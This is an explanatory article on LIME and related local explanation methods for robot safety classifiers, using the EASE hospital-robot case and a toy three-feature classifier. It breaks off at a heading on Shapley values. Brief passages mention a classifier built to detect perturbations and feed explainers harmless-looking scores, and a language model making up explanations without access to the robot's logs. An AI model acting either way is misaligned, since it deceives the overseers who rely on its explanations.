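# Model-agnostic explanations of single safety predictions in human-robot work

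## What a safety classifier predicts and what an operator needs to know

A safety classifier is a learned model that uses a description of a robot's current situation to predict whether that situation will turn out safe or unsafe. Some safety classifiers predict danger in the next second or two. Others predict whether a whole task that the robot shares with people, such as escorting a patient through a hospital, will succeed or fail. The inputs are called features, and they might include the distance to the nearest person or the robot's speed. The output is a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a label. The operator, whoever supervises the robot or works beside it, receives the label and has to act on it.

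A label alone is a poor basis for acting. "Unsafe" might mean that a person is standing too close or that the system has mistaken a coat on a hook for a person, and the two call for different responses. Looking inside the classifier rarely helps, since an accurate one may combine hundreds of small decision trees or many thousands of numerical weights. Model-agnostic explanation methods instead feed the classifier altered copies of the situation, record how its score changes, and use those changes to work out which features mattered for that one prediction.

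### The certified layer underneath

A learned classifier normally comes on top of safety functions that involve no learning. For industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the 2025 edition of the standard ISO 10218-1, covers the protective stop, the monitoring of speed limits, and speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or halts as a person comes near. These functions follow rules that an engineer wrote down. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed soldering robot on a Korean motor production line. For an adaptive version of its stop zone they compute the distance $S$ within which a person's presence must halt the robot:

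$$S = (v_h + v_r)\,t_r + v_h t_s + b + C + z$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and of the robot part, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_s$ the stopping time, $b$ the braking distance and $C$ a safety margin. The last term, $z$, allows for errors in the measured positions of robot and person. With their values (a person moving at 2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.01 s, a margin of 0.21 m and 0.056 m for the remaining terms), the distance is 0.49 m for a part at rest and 0.54 m for one moving at 0.5 m/s. An operator who wants to know why the robot stopped can get the complete answer from this calculation, without an explanation method.

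Fixed distance rules stop the robot too often. Kim and colleagues replayed sensor recordings from the production of ten motors with workers present. A rule that halted the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table would have added 23% to production time. Their learned monitor, a neural network that uses laser-scanner points to predict which parts of the surrounding space an obstacle occupies, added 9%. The robot stops if obstacles fill more than 0.1% of an inner zone, and slows to 70% of normal speed if they fill that much of the outer zone only. The worker sees a lamp that glows red, yellow or green. If it turns red for no visible reason, there is no simple formula the worker can check to find out why.

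Kim and colleagues describe this monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. According to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), safety components for industrial use need certification under ISO 13849-1:2023, which rates them from level a to level e, and the approaches that can currently obtain it assume worst-case human motion at all times. Learned components in general fit badly into such schemes. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain that a programmer writes ordinary software from a specification, whereas a learned model extracts its rules from training data, so the data and the training process would need specifying too. They found no certification method for such systems at the time. It is therefore sensible to place a learned classifier beside or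 above the certified functions, where it can warn the operator or slow the robot while those functions provide the safety guarantee.

Hospitals complicate this further because ISO's industrial standard excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. A separate ISO document, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval and will replace the 2014 edition.

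### What follows an alarm

Many current safety classifiers monitor robot arms that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for such robots. When its score crosses a threshold, either the robot abandons the task or a human monitor takes over. Newer designs are meant to allow more time to respond. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a second predictor, which forecasts where a proposed action will lead before the robot carries it out. Even so, a person beside a moving arm has seconds to respond, while someone supervising a robot on a hospital errand may have minutes.

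The classifier's label can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a failure by calling an unsafe or failing case safe, or raise a false alarm by calling a safe or successful case unsafe. (In some papers "false positive" means the first error and in others the second, depending on whether success or failure counts as the positive outcome.) Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) computes one score for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and another for how uncertain its planned actions are. An alarm that requires both scores to cross their thresholds keeps false alarms down and still predicts 91% of failures. An alarm that requires only one catches more failures and catches them earlier, but interrupts more good runs. The paper suggests the second version where a failure could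 endanger people.

Even when a classifier has good error rates, the operator still needs to know what to do when the alarm goes off. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of simulated robot arms at many points during a task, then replayed the task from each point with different responses. They counted a point as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least one half. In one set of 66 failing runs, only 14 contained a point that was recoverable by carrying on. When the robot could also choose a scripted recovery move, 34 did. So whether an alarm comes in time depends partly on what the responder can do.

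They also compared the time saved by stopping a failing run early with the time lost to resetting and retrying after a false alarm. Under their assumptions, even a detector that caught every failure at the first instant could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of the successful runs before the resets cancelled the savings. Those assumptions suit tabletop tasks in a simulator, where a failed attempt only wastes time. If a failure can injure someone, a much higher rate of false alarms may be acceptable. But an operator who gets many alarms has to decide which of them justify a stop, and the score alone is weak evidence for that decision.

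### Why, why not, and what if

People rarely want the full causal history of a robot's decision. According to the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), several studies have found that questions about plans are contrastive, meaning that people ask why the robot did one thing instead of another. An operator can phrase such a question about a safety classifier's prediction in three ways.

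An operator who asks "Why unsafe?" wants to know which features led to the present score. One who asks "Why not safe?" wants to know what would have to be different for the classifier to predict "safe". One who asks "What if I slow the robot down?" wants to know what label the classifier would give after that change. The what-if question is the easiest to answer and requires no approximation, because someone can enter the lower speed, leave the other features alone and read off the new score. That score shows only what the classifier would predict, which may differ from what would happen in the ward.

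For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos or read short texts about household robots. Why-questions made up 9.8% of these, and 28% of the why-questions named an explicit alternative. Questions about potential problems, including what the robot would do if something went wrong, made up 6.1%. Yet participants gave their highest importance ratings to questions about hypothetical difficulties and about how the robot makes sure it is acting correctly. They rated why-questions second from the bottom, although research in the field has mostly focused on them. This ranking may not apply to operators, because the participants were considering robots that cook and fold laundry, and none of them had to respond to an alarm. Still, it is some evidence that operators need more than a ranked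 list of reasons.

Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model may make up its answer to an operator's question if it has no access to the robot's logs and decision process. The answer will sound like an explanation but have no connection to what the robot did.

### Local, model-agnostic, faithful

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the list of feature values in the present situation, and $f(x)$ is the score. An explanation is local if it accounts for this one score, and global if it describes how $f$ behaves on average over many situations. A method is model-agnostic if it only needs to submit inputs to $f$ and read the resulting scores. Such a method still works when engineers switch to another kind of classifier, or when a supplier will not disclose how the classifier works. The drawback is that all its information about $f$ comes from perturbations, which are altered copies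 of $x$, and someone has to choose which alterations to try.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what $f$ computes. If $f$ does not use speed to compute a score, an explanation that gives speed as the main reason for that score is unfaithful, even if it sounds plausible to a safety engineer. An explanation can be faithful even when $f$ is wrong.

Between the ward and the operator's decision, then, there are three separate things that can fail:

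- The classifier can be wrong about the world, as when it labels a mission safe and the patient collapses halfway.
- The explanation can be wrong about the classifier, as when it blames the battery for a score that came from the patient's health.
- The operator can misread an explanation that is perfectly correct.

A prediction can be wrong, an explanation can misrepresent how the classifier reached it, or a person can misread the explanation. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction is still useful, because a person who can see the room may notice that the classifier is reacting to a coat. Even when the prediction is right, an unfaithful explanation does harm later by leading the operator to fix the wrong thing. To catch a wrong prediction, we can compare it with what happened or with a reference check, which is a slower and more trusted evaluation of the same situation. Catching an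 unfaithful explanation takes further queries to the classifier, and catching a misreading takes a study of what people do with the explanations.

### EASE: a hospital robot with a formal model behind it

Most published explanations of robot classifiers are not checked against a reference. An exception is EASE, which Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023) built around a simulated hospital ward in *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*. A robot escorts a patient from the entrance to a waiting room. It then follows a doctor to a storage room to collect equipment and carries the equipment behind the doctor to the analysis room. Finally, it returns for the patient and escorts them to the doctor. *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, defines mission success for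 an earlier version of the system as the robot delivering all the services within a time limit that the designer sets.

The classifier sees seven features:

| Feature | Concerns | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Free-will profile | Patient | focused, nominal, inattentive |
| Health status | Patient | healthy, sick, unsteady |
| Age group | Patient | young, elderly |
| Starting position, x | Doctor | 0 to 50 m |
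| Starting position, y | Doctor | 0 to 8 m |
| Speed | Robot | 30 to 100 cm/s |
| Battery charge | Robot | 11.1 to 12.4 V |

The classifier is based on a formal model of the ward made up of five stochastic hybrid automata, which are state machines with continuous quantities and random choices. They represent the patient, the doctor, the robot, its battery and an orchestrator that issues commands and suggestions. When the orchestrator suggests walking, a standing patient walks with probability 0.99 if focused and 0.95 if nominal. Fatigue rises while the patient walks and falls while the patient stands, at random rates that depend on age and health. An escort is complete only when the robot is close to both the destination and the patient, and the patient's fatigue is below a set maximum.

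The training labels come from statistical model checking. For each set of values for the seven features, the model checker runs many simulations of a formal model of the mission and computes a confidence interval $[p-\epsilon,\ p+\epsilon]$ for the probability that every service finishes in time. Bersani and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.05$. The case gets the label "success" if the lower end of the interval exceeds a threshold the user chooses, and "failure" otherwise.

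Each such evaluation took 436 seconds on average. In seven minutes the doctor may have walked to the other end of the ward, so the model checker is too slow to use during a mission. The classifier is fast enough because it makes a prediction in 72 microseconds, about six million times faster.

To choose the classifier, Bersani and colleagues drew 500 random combinations of features, had the model checker label them, and compared six types of model by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test for a model trained on the rest. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked success gets a higher success score than a randomly picked failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. They chose gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It reached a median AUC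 of 0.988, and a closely related variant reached 0.985, a difference they treat as negligible. A neural network reached only 0.603, and a single decision tree reached 0.926. Operators could have followed the single tree's predictions step by step, but it was less accurate than gradient boosting.

#### How often it is wrong

For the final test Bersani and colleagues drew a second sample of 500 combinations and compared the classifier's labels with the model checker's. (The cells of their published table add up to 501.)

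| | Classifier predicts failure | Classifier predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker finds failure | 294 | 13 |
| Model checker finds success | 12 | 182 |

They report error rates of 0.026 and 0.024. These are easy to misread because they are the 13 missed failures and the 12 false alarms divided by the total number of predictions. The more usual measure is the share of failures that the classifier missed, which is 13 of 307, or 4.2%. It raised a false alarm on 12 of 194 successes, or 6.2%. The classifier is still good, but its rate of missed failures, which an operator presumably cares about most, is more than one and a half times the published figure.

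An operator might also want to know how likely a given label is to be wrong. In the test, 13 of the 195 predicted successes (6.7%) were failures. That figure depends on how common failures are, and 61% of the test cases were failures because the sample was spread evenly over all combinations of features, including unusual ones. A working hospital would be unlikely to keep a robot that failed that often. If 5% of real missions failed and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 48 of the 50 failures in 1,000 missions and raise 59 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false. An explanation would have to help the operator tell true alarms from false ones.

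All of these are disagreements with a simulation, and no patient took part in the test. If real patients tire in ways that the automata do not capture, the classifier and the model checker can give the same result and both be wrong about what happens on the ward.

#### What its explanations look like

EASE explains single predictions with LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the classifier's scores around the case in question. The main published example has an elderly, healthy patient with a nominal free-will profile and a robot with 12.2 V of charge travelling at 40 cm/s, and its success score is 0.028. A robot speed at or below 49.6 cm/s carries the largest weight towards failure, 0.35, while the patient's health and nominal profile count against failure, at −0.24. When Bersani and colleagues raised only the speed, to 85 cm/s, the score rose to 0.969, and the patient's health and profile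 became the main reasons for the predicted success, with a top weight of 0.21.

This explanation is useful because it identifies something a person can change. In an example from the earlier version, by contrast, the main reason for a predicted failure was the patient's "disobedient" free-will profile (weight 0.56), which nobody can adjust directly.

Bersani and colleagues ran the model checker on both cases. It put the probability of success in the interval [0, 0.1] at 40 cm/s and in [0.87, 0.97] at 85 cm/s, and they describe the classifier's two scores as consistent with these intervals. The score and the interval are both low in the first case and both high in the second, but closer agreement can't be expected because they measure different things. The classifier learned from yes-or-no labels, so its score expresses confidence that a case belongs among the successes, while the interval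 estimates how often the mission would succeed over many runs.

More importantly, the comparison tests the classifier at two points, not the weights LIME assigned. Because only the speed changed, the result supports the claim that speed mattered a great deal here, but it doesn't show whether the 0.35 weight is the right size or whether health belongs where it is in the ranking. If LIME had listed battery charge as the second most important reason, the two scores and the two intervals would have been the same. To test the rest of the list, someone would have to change the other features too and query the classifier again each time. Repeating the model checker's part of the test during a mission would be delayed by the seven-minute wait.

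An operator could easily misread the local explanation "the robot is too slow" as a general rule that faster is better. Bersani and colleagues also computed global explanations, which give the average predicted success as one feature varies. For speed, this average peaks between 75 and 85 cm/s and falls above 85, so an operator who set the robot to its maximum of 100 cm/s would overshoot the peak.

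The label "failure" can mislead in a subtler way. In EASE, it means that the mission did not finish in time and as planned, which covers much more than collisions. A slow robot can fail the mission by running out of time, whereas a classifier that predicted collisions would more likely treat high speed as the danger. Someone who reads the EASE output as a statement about physical safety might speed up a robot beside an elderly patient, believing that this makes the patient safer, and the weights would not reveal the mistake. The operator has to know what the classifier predicts before an explanation of the prediction can help, and the certified speed limits have to apply regardless of the explanation.

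### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

EASE has too many possible inputs for anyone to check an explanation completely, but this can be done for a classifier with three yes-or-no features. The one used here is invented for illustration and does not represent a real robot. Its features are $N$ (a person is near), $F$ (the robot is moving fast) and $O$ (the robot's view is partly occluded). The score here is an unsafe score, so a high score means danger. It is 0.9 if $N$ and at least one of $F$ and $O$ are true, and 0.1 otherwise. Any score above 0.5 gets the label "unsafe".

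| Person near ($N$) | Robot fast ($F$) | View occluded ($O$) | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 |
| yes | no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

The case to explain is the last row, where all three features are true. If the person steps away, the score falls to 0.1. Slowing the robot alone leaves the score at 0.9 because the view is still occluded, and clearing the view alone leaves it there because the robot is still fast. Doing both lowers the score to 0.1. The table shows everything the classifier computes, but it doesn't settle whether speed is a reason for this alarm, and explanation methods differ on that question.

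## Local linear approximation: LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a classifier near a single case with a weighted sum of that case's features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoning that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to a single input. A weighted sum is easy to read because each feature gets one number, whose sign shows which label the feature favours and whose size shows how strongly.

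In one of their demonstrations, a text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the test posts. For one post, LIME put large weights on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group, so the classifier had learned to recognise message headers. The accuracy figure could not have revealed this, because the test posts had the same headers. LIME might similarly reveal that a safety classifier had learned to react to coats.

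### From a situation to a list of weights

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for text and images. For tables of numbers, such as speeds and distances, the public software adds a binning step. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure for continuous features:

1. Cut each feature into four bins, so that a quarter of the training data falls into each. In the hospital system EASE, the slowest bin for robot speed ends at 49.6 cm/s and the fastest begins at 82.65 cm/s.
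2. Draw 5,000 perturbations. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Query the classifier on every perturbation and record the score.
4. Recode each perturbation $z$ as a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the feature is in the same bin as in the case being explained.
5. Give each perturbation a closeness value, which falls as the number of zeros rises.
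6. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, so that close perturbations count for more, and display the largest weights.

The operator sees only the result of the last step, for example the line "robot_speed <= 49.60" next to a bar of length 0.35.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as an optimisation. Among a family $G$ of simple models, LIME picks the surrogate $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

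The loss $L$ adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the closeness $\pi_x(z)$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the surrogate simple. In the original version, it is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ features, so the reader gets at most $K$ reasons. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then refits the surrogate using only those features. For tables, if the user doesn't request feature selection, the default is a milder penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this penalty makes practically no difference at the default settings.

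The function $\pi_x$ is called the proximity kernel. For tables it is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of features that have left their bin and $\nu$ is the kernel width. A small width makes the fit depend on near-copies of the case, while a large one lets everything count almost equally. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\nu = \sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ features. With seven features, a perturbation that changes one of them gets a closeness of 0.91, and one that changes all seven still gets 0.51.

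LIME's default kernel is very wide. Each continuous feature stays in its bin only one time in four, so with seven such features a typical perturbation changes five, and only about one in 16,000 changes none. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from situations quite unlike the one the operator is looking at, and the kernel reduces their weight by at most half, so the explanation is not very local.

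### The three-input classifier under LIME

The invented classifier with three yes-or-no features needs no bins, and we can query all eight inputs instead of sampling. With equal weight on each input, the best-fitting sum is

$$g = -0.1 + 0.6\,N + 0.2\,F + 0.2\,O$$

Because the eight inputs are balanced, each weight is the difference between two averages. The score averages 0.7 over the four inputs with a person near and 0.1 over the four without, which gives 0.6 for $N$. It averages 0.5 when the robot is fast and 0.3 when it is slow, which gives 0.2 for $F$. The weight for occlusion is calculated the same way.

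For the explained case, where all three features are true, the surrogate gives exactly the true score, 0.9. Where a person is near but the robot is slow and the view is clear, it gives 0.5, while the true score is 0.1. Where none of the features is true, it gives −0.1, which is not a possible score. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.73.

Slowing the robot would leave the score at 0.9, although an operator might expect it to fall to 0.7 because this explanation gives speed a weight of 0.2. That weight is an average over four situations. Speed changes the score by 0.8 in one of them (person near, view clear) and has no effect in the other three, including the actual one. A weighted sum cannot express that either of two conditions is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier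 is strongly non-linear even close to the case.

The kernel width changes the answer too. These are the weights for the same case and the same eight inputs, with the table kernel and no penalty:

| Kernel width | Person near ($N$) | Robot fast ($F$) | View occluded ($O$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 (the default for three features) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
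| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The kernel width determines whether LIME measures the effect of changing speed while the rest of the situation stays the same (narrow) or the average effect of speed across many combinations of conditions (wide). Both measurements are legitimate, but the operator sees a bar labelled "robot fast" in either case and cannot tell which one it shows.

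With realistic classifiers, changing the width can reverse the sign of a feature's weight as well as change its size. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this happen to one feature when they used many different widths to explain one prediction of a model trained on wine data. They had already proved in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that, for a simplified version of LIME, a parameter setting can make important features disappear from the explanation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) write in *BayLIME* that there is no effective way to find the best width, and that the usual strategy is to try several and see whether the explanations make sense. This is a bad way to choose the width for a safety classifier because it favours whichever explanation the engineer expected.

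### What the hospital weights measure

For wide kernels, Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for the weight $\beta_j$ of feature $j$ that makes it much easier to interpret. With $p$ bins per feature and many perturbations,

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in its present bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the perturbations. A little algebra turns this into the average score with the feature in its present bin minus the average score with the feature in any other bin.

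In the failing case that Bersani and colleagues published, speed had a weight of 0.35 towards failure. This means roughly that, across perturbations that vary the patient, doctor position and battery level, the predicted chance of failure averages 0.35 higher when the robot is in the slowest speed bin. Yet when they raised the speed to 85 cm/s for the actual patient, the success score rose by 0.94. The two numbers differ so much because LIME's perturbations include inattentive and unsteady patients. Predicted success for these patients averages 0.15 or less in the study's global plots, so speed can have little effect on their predictions.

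So 0.35 is far too low an estimate of what the operator can achieve by speeding up the robot for this patient. It is a fair guide to which feature to try first, but one what-if query to the classifier gives the exact size of the effect with less computation.

### What the bins hide

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives two cases the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, if their feature values fall into the same bins. In EASE, every speed above 82.65 cm/s shares a bin, so a robot at 85 cm/s and a robot at 100 cm/s get the same line, "robot_speed > 82.65", with the same weight. The study's global plots show predicted success falling above 85 cm/s, but neither the label nor the weight reflects this.

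At the edge of a bin, by contrast, a tiny change can produce a different explanation. In the published EASE case, the doctor happens to start at 30.625 m along the ward and 7.612 m across it, both exactly on the upper edges of their bins. If the doctor had stood a centimetre further along, LIME would have compared the case with a different bin. This would matter little here, because the doctor's position ranks below speed, health and free-will profile. It would matter more for a collision classifier if the distance to the nearest person were on an edge.

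Bins also distort the sizes of the weights. Suppose the score rises steadily with a feature whose values are spread evenly over its range. The weight compares the present bin with the others, so with four bins it is three times as large in an outer bin as in an inner one, even though the slope is the same. With five bins, the weight is zero in the middle one. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero. A low weight for distance may therefore mean that the classifier ignores distance, or only that the person is standing at a medium distance.

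Their theory also has reassuring results. If the classifier does not use a feature, that feature's weight is zero up to sampling noise, though a zero weight does not imply that the classifier ignores the feature, as the five-bin case shows. For a linear classifier, each weight is the corresponding coefficient multiplied by a factor that depends on the bins. A small change to the classifier can change the explanation only slightly.

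LIME's weights can be misleading for classifiers made of decision trees, such as the one in EASE. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a small tree on a surface that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave a feature a large weight even in cases far from the bump, where the score did not change, if the case lined up with the bump along that feature's axis. The researchers expect this artefact to fade as the number of features grows, because such alignments become rarer. Their theorems also assume that the case lies within the range of the data that set the bins, so they guarantee nothing about values outside it. Such values may occur when something unusual is happening, which is when an operator is especially likely to want an explanation.

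### Different answers on different runs

Later tests contradict Ribeiro and colleagues' description of LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a forest of 500 decision trees to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 features. They then ran LIME 100 times on the same patient, with 1,000 perturbations each time, and asked for the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

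They measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1. Over 20 runs on one patient, LIME averaged 0.61 for the top feature alone and 0.59 for the top five. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (24 hourly readings of 25 measurements), the averages for two patients ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a linear surrogate with a few features suits such a network at all, and they call explaining time series an open problem. Many safety classifiers for robots take a history of sensor readings as input, so this doubt applies to them too.

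By a rough calculation, with 5,000 perturbations and four bins, the standard deviation of a feature's weight between runs should be about 0.02 at most. In the EASE case, the gap between speed, at 0.35, and the next features, at 0.24, is far larger, so speed should remain the top reason. With only 100 perturbations, that maximum rises to about 0.12, and the order of the leading reasons could easily change.

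Whether 5,000 queries are practical depends on the classifier's speed. EASE's classifier would take about a third of a second to process them. Zhao and colleagues used a large image network on which LIME could process only about 100 perturbations in 20 seconds. Three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different parts of the same photograph of a dog.

Using more perturbations reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the sources of uncertainty in LIME, and Zhou and colleagues summarise its list as sampling, parameter choice and variability in the classifier. Even a perfectly repeatable explanation can therefore depend on an arbitrary kernel width.

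### Perturbations that could not happen

LIME draws each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even features highly correlated in the training data are therefore uncorrelated in the perturbations.

In a shared workspace, many features physically depend on each other. Suppose a classifier receives the robot's speed, the person's speed and the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap between them shrinks. LIME will generate perturbations such as one in which neither is moving but the gap shrinks at 1.5 m/s. The classifier returns a score for this input, but nothing in its training data resembled it, so the score depends on how the classifier happens to extrapolate. The surrogate must fit this score along with the others. If enough perturbations are physically impossible, the surrogate's weights describe the classifier's behaviour in situations that no robot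 will meet.

EASE largely avoids this problem. Its designers chose the features of their training cases at random, so LIME's perturbations closely resemble the cases the classifier learned from. This would not be true of a classifier trained on recordings of real movement. Engineers can reduce the problem by perturbing only the underlying quantities, such as positions and velocities, and recomputing the closing speed from them, but the explanation is then in terms of those quantities. Someone could also exploit the difference between perturbations and real inputs by building a classifier that detects the perturbations and gives them harmless-looking scores, which misleads any method that relies on such queries.

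### Repairs and what they gain

S-LIME deals with sampling noise by working out how many perturbations a case needs. LIME's selection step adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the candidate that correlates best with the error still left. Zhou and colleagues test whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up that a fresh draw would probably put them in the same order. If it isn't, they calculate the required number of perturbations and start again with

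$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p}}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the present number, $Z_p$ is the observed lead in standard errors and $Z_\alpha$ is the lead that the chosen confidence level demands. With a lead of 0.8 and a demand of 1.64, the method needs about four times as many.

On the tumour data, S-LIME raised the Jaccard index from 0.61 to 1 for the top feature and from 0.59 to 0.85 for the top five. On the sepsis network, the values rose to between 0.78 and 1. The comparison is unequal because LIME used 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the tumour data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. S-LIME's contribution is a rule for when to stop adding perturbations. If two features matter equally, no number of perturbations will separate them, and S-LIME stops when it reaches the cap.

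*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses a fault in LIME that arises when the kernel is very narrow, as it is by default for images. For images, a perturbation blanks out some regions of the picture. With 20 regions, blanking half of them gives a closeness of about $10^{-70}$, and blanking even one gives about $10^{-7}$. The data then have almost no effect on the objective, so the penalty dominates, the weights shrink towards zero and their ranking becomes random. Tan and colleagues instead build the closeness into the sampling. They draw near perturbations often and far ones rarely, then weight them all equally. They prove that, given enough samples, this converges to the same explanation as LIME, and that LIME may need exponentially more samples to get there.

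In the GLIME paper's tests on 100 photographs, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 regions stayed near 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. Part of that gain may not reflect better explanations. By the paper's sampling formula, the version of GLIME that matches LIME would blank any given region about once in nine million draws at the default kernel width, so nearly all of its 400 samples would be the unaltered photograph. A fit to identical copies is stable but uninformative. Better evidence comes from wider kernels, where GLIME still needed fewer samples than LIME, and from a version that adds random noise around the original input, so that every sample is altered.

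None of this helps much with tables of features, where the penalty hardly matters and LIME's default kernel is so wide that the explanation is barely local. For images, the default kernel is instead so narrow that the explanation is unstable.

BayLIME stabilises the weights by combining them with prior knowledge. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal closeness $w$ for all $n$ samples, Zhao and colleagues show that the final weight is

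$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior guess, $\hat\beta$ is the weight estimated from the new samples alone, $\lambda$ is how many samples the guess counts as, and $\alpha$ measures how precisely a straight line fits the scores. If the guess for speed is 0.40 and counts as 50 samples, and the new samples give 0.25 and effectively count as 100, the result is 0.30. The guess stays the same across runs and kernel widths, so the result varies less with both. Zhao and colleagues report significant improvements over LIME in consistency and robustness to the kernel width, and better fidelity than both LIME and SHAP, a method based on game theory.

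The explanation then depends on the source of the prior guess. Suggested sources are explanations of similar cases, other explanation methods, and verification results. For EASE, it would be a mistake to take the guess from the model checker. The model checker is more trustworthy than the classifier about the ward, but the weights are supposed to describe the classifier. If the classifier had learned something false about battery charge, a prior based on the ward model would pull the explanation towards the truth about batteries and help conceal the error.

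*Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* (Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from safety engineering. SMILE surrounds each perturbation with a small cloud of further samples and averages the classifier's scores over the cloud. It then compares that cloud with one around the original case, using the Wasserstein distance, which for a single feature is the area between the two clouds' cumulative distribution curves. Averaging makes the explanation less sensitive to abrupt local jumps in the score, but it requires many more queries, and Aslansefat and colleagues concede that it can make the explanation less precise about individual features. This may be a poor trade-off for a safety classifier, since an abrupt change at a certain distance could be what the operator needs to know about.

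SMILE's clearest gain is against a classifier built to draw attention to an irrelevant feature. That feature received 99.6% of LIME's total weight, 32.1% of SMILE's and 24.9% of SHAP's, so SMILE did far better than LIME and slightly worse than SHAP. The stability test is less convincing. It found S-LIME somewhat unstable on a formula in which two features matter exactly equally, so there was no right order to find. In Zhou and colleagues' own version of the formula, the two features differed slightly in importance. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) extends the method to systems that edit images, with heat maps showing which words in an instruction influenced the result.

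Another response to unreliable explanations is to combine several. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) grades the feature rankings from LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method for simplicity, faithfulness and stability, then merges them, giving more weight to those with better grades. The test cases for stability come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce realistic data, which avoids unrealistic inputs. The paper tests the approach on forests of decision trees and five data sets, including credit and health records. Merging can dampen the quirks of one method, but it can't remove faults the methods share, and it hides their disagreement from the operator.

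The most direct recent test of realistic perturbations uses text. LIME deletes words at random and leaves broken sentences, which are unrealistic in the same way as the impossible closing speed. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill each gap with a plausible alternative while keeping all other words fixed. On 150 sentences from three collections, its weights agreed with the words that human annotators had marked as decisive 34%, 87% and 135% better than LIME's did.

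Those percentages look better than the underlying AUC scores. The 135% improvement reaches only 0.598, which is not far above guessing. The scores also measure agreement with human judgement about which words should matter, which is not the same as which words the classifier used. The design still carries over to robots, perhaps more easily than to language, because a simulator that obeys the laws of motion can supply perturbations in which the closing speed always fits the movement of the robot and the person.

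## Dividing the score among the inputs: Shapley values and KernelSHAP

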